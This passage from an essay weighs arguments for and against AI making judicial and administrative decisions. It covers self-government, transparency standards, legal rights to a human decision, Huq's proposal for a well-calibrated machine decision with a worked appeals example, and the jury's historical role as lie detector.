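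But part of her case does depend on skill. She writes that AI can't weigh outcomes in light of experience or shared ideals. She also says that AI considers how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must consider what kind it is and whether it calls for more discussion. An experiment could test whether AI can do these things. Even if AI could do them, her claim about self-government would be unaffected.

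In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) make a related argument about interpreting the law. Newsom had hoped that a language model might reveal what ordinary people mean by "landscaping." Pruss and Allen reply that applying a legal term always involves value judgments, and that crowdsourcing its meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. Even a model that reported popular usage perfectly wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody voted for popular usage. Their argument doesn't cover other parts of judging, such as working out what happened.

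Eric Alston and William Lehr apply the point about values more widely in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They argue that computation can't replace judgment where the law rests on values that people still dispute. One of their examples is a case whose facts are settled but don't determine which side of the legal line it falls on. Their argument depends on skill if they mean that AI would choose badly in such cases, but not if they mean that the people who live under a law should settle its disputed values.

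One reply is that a community can govern itself by delegating. Voters already let cameras catch speeding drivers, and they could let AI decide some cases too. Communities have also used juries to protect their own members, as when all-white juries in the American South acquitted white men who had killed Black people. And most convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, without a jury. The argument is still serious for criminal verdicts, but it gives little reason to prefer a human for diagnosis, because patients don't need their peers to decide whether a lump is cancerous.

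### Reasons should be open to challenge

Someone who loses a benefit or goes to jail should be able to find out the reasons and dispute them. A risk score without an explanation doesn't allow this, even if the score is usually right.

Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, declines to hear most cases and doesn't explain why. He adds that algorithms do contain reasons, which people supplied when they chose the goal and the data. People can also challenge an AI's decision in ways that no official would put up with. Someone refused a loan could run the application again with one fact changed and learn that another $200 a month in income would have changed the result. This argument therefore supports letting people question decisions and get them reversed, but it doesn't necessarily support having humans make the decisions.

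### Whether AI must be more transparent than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People may decide on a hunch and find reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues would generally ask AI for the kind of explanation we accept from people, such as which facts counted most, and not for an account of its inner workings. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* gives the similar example of a hiring committee, which may say that a candidate's references were unconvincing without anyone asking what happened in the members' brains.

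Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society.

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic stability system that relied heavily on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, the sensor failed, the system pushed the plane's nose down and 189 people died. A human-style explanation would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but that wouldn't help an engineer prevent another crash, because the fault lay in the design. They argue that people can inspect and change software more easily than brains, and so are more responsible for what it does. They add that some neural networks may rely on patterns that match no human concept,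 in which case their decisions have no human-style explanation.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that asking more of AI than of people isn't a double standard. He thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and may go wrong in new ways. On his view, we should be just as wary of a new kind of human who was equally unpredictable. Hill probably exaggerates how alike people are, given how far apart two judges' asylum decisions can be, though even those judges were choosing between two familiar outcomes.

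The two sides are partly discussing different needs. Someone refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against them, and Zerilli and colleagues are right that technical detail would rarely help. A safety inspector needs the technical detail, as the Boeing example shows. Hill's argument is also about safety, so it would weaken if AI proved reliable over many years. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that decisions people can't understand threaten their autonomy, which would be a reason for transparency even if AI were reliable. This reason applies whoever makes the decision, so it requires more openness from human officials too.

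### The law reserves the decision to people

The simplest argument for a human decision is that the law requires one. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law," and Vos believes AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that some people disagree. He says the right to a human judge is so entrenched that only legislation could change it. According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, governments including those of Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions.

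Vos's objection doesn't depend on accuracy, because he expects AI decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones. He would allow AI decisions where both sides give free and informed consent. This condition may be hard to meet, because a small business that can get an AI decision in minutes at no charge may not feel free to wait two years for a human one.

One reply is that legislatures can change the law, so a legal requirement for a human judge doesn't show that there should be one. The law may also require less than it seems to. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which may still allow decisions that a person merely signs. Vos himself expects that a judge with 1,000 AI recommendations to check would end up approving them.

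A better reason for some of these laws is that judges act as a check on the government. Gabrielle Appleby, an Australian legal scholar, calls judges "key constitutional actors" in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Part of their role is to rule against the government when the law requires it, and many constitutions protect judges' jobs and pay for that purpose. A government that controlled an AI judge could change all its future rulings with one update, however accurate its past rulings had been. An independent body could perhaps control the system and publish every change, but a country would have to set up that body before it replaced its judges.

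### Huq's alternative to a right to a human decision

Huq examines four kinds of justification for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. The first is accuracy, but he thinks machines are often more accurate than humans on tasks that both can perform. The second is the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons. The third is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals, to which he replies that human officials also rely on generalizations. The fourth concerns wider effects, such as the power that AI gives to governments and large companies. Huq shares this worry but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by demanding human decisions one at a time.

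Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into it and found the mistake, which seems to support giving everyone in her position a right to a human decision. Huq answers that people with weak claims will appeal too, and that officials will wrongly grant some of those appeals.

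Suppose that an AI system wrongly refuses 100 people and correctly refuses 1,900. Of these, 60 and 600 appeal, and the official who hears them is right 85% of the time:

$$\text{wrongful refusals fixed: } 0.85 \times 60 = 51$$

$$\text{correct refusals reversed: } 0.15 \times 600 = 90$$

The appeals add 39 errors overall. They are still worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone is more than about 1.8 times (90/51) as bad as wrongly paying someone, which is easy to believe when the refusal leaves a family without a home. If appellants bring documents that raise the official's accuracy to 95%, the appeals fix 57 wrongful refusals and reverse only 30 correct ones. Huq's objection is therefore weaker when people can supply facts the system never had than when officials just look at the same file again.

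Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. It would include protections for privacy, equality and due process. Courts and regulators would try to fix the system for everyone instead of correcting one person's result, which would help people who don't know how to appeal. But improving the system later would not have helped Taylor, who needed a home at once.

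Huq also says machines should not make decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments," or predict something that nobody can measure well. This puts him closer to Sumption than his argument first suggests, since both would keep people in charge of much of what happens in a criminal court. Huq would, however, accept machines for predictions such as who will miss a court date.

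### Whether people feel more fairly treated

People often see human decisions as fairer. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites earlier research that found this in hiring and in evaluating employees' work. It attributes the difference to a belief that algorithms lack intuition and can't make subjective judgments. So even this preference may rest on a belief that humans are more skilled, and in hiring the evidence for that skill is poor. But Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' experiment suggested that the mere presence of a person may be enough for some people.

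People may not choose what they say is fair. Jabarian and Henkel offered some applicants a choice of interviewer, and 78% chose the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, since the AI was available at any hour and many applicants for entry-level jobs need work soon. The result shows that most of them did not dislike AI enough to give up that convenience, but not that they thought AI was fairer. They were also choosing only who would ask the questions, not who would decide. Researchers could learn more by offering applicants a person and an AI at the same hour.

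According to Vos, eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. Buyers may accept this because a late parcel isn't worth a longer argument, but they might not accept an automated decision that took away custody of their child.

Attitudes may also change with experience. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to use AI. If so, Sumption's prediction about adverse decisions would become less accurate, but this would not weaken the arguments about self-government and judicial independence.

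### The jury as lie detector

*The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector* (1997), by the legal historian George Fisher, gives a historical account of why courts rely on jurors to detect lies, a skill that people lack. Fisher argued that English and American courts long barred the parties, and others with a stake in the case, from testifying so that juries would not have to choose between witnesses who contradicted each other under oath. Reformers removed these bars during the nineteenth century, and jurors increasingly had to decide who was lying.

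Courts let juries decide which witnesses to believe, but Fisher did not think this was because juries were good at it. A jury gives its verdict without reasons, so outsiders can rarely show that it believed the wrong witness. That helps the verdict settle the dispute and protects public confidence in the courts.

Having twelve jurors does little to make up for their lack of skill at detecting lies. If each juror could tell whether a witness was lying 54% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote (with ties broken by a coin toss) would be right about 61% of the time. But jurors watch the same witness, so they will often make the same mistake. Juries also hear other evidence, which probably helps them much more than having twelve members does.

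If Fisher is right, a more accurate AI might be worse at ending disputes, because its openness would make its decisions easier to challenge and harder to accept as final. Lawyers could run it again with the evidence in a different order and publish every case in which its answer changed.

An institution can reasonably settle disputes by a method that involves no skill, as long as it is honest about that. Some American states break tied elections by drawing lots, and nobody claims that this method picks the better candidate. Courts, however, tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor, which implies that demeanor helps to reveal the truth. If jurors misread a nervous witness, they may convict an innocent defendant in a verdict that the public trusts.

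A jury could still represent the community and share responsibility for the punishment if judges told jurors that demeanor is weak evidence and that they should check testimony against the other facts. Some people might then trust verdicts less, but their trust would at least be based on what juries can do.
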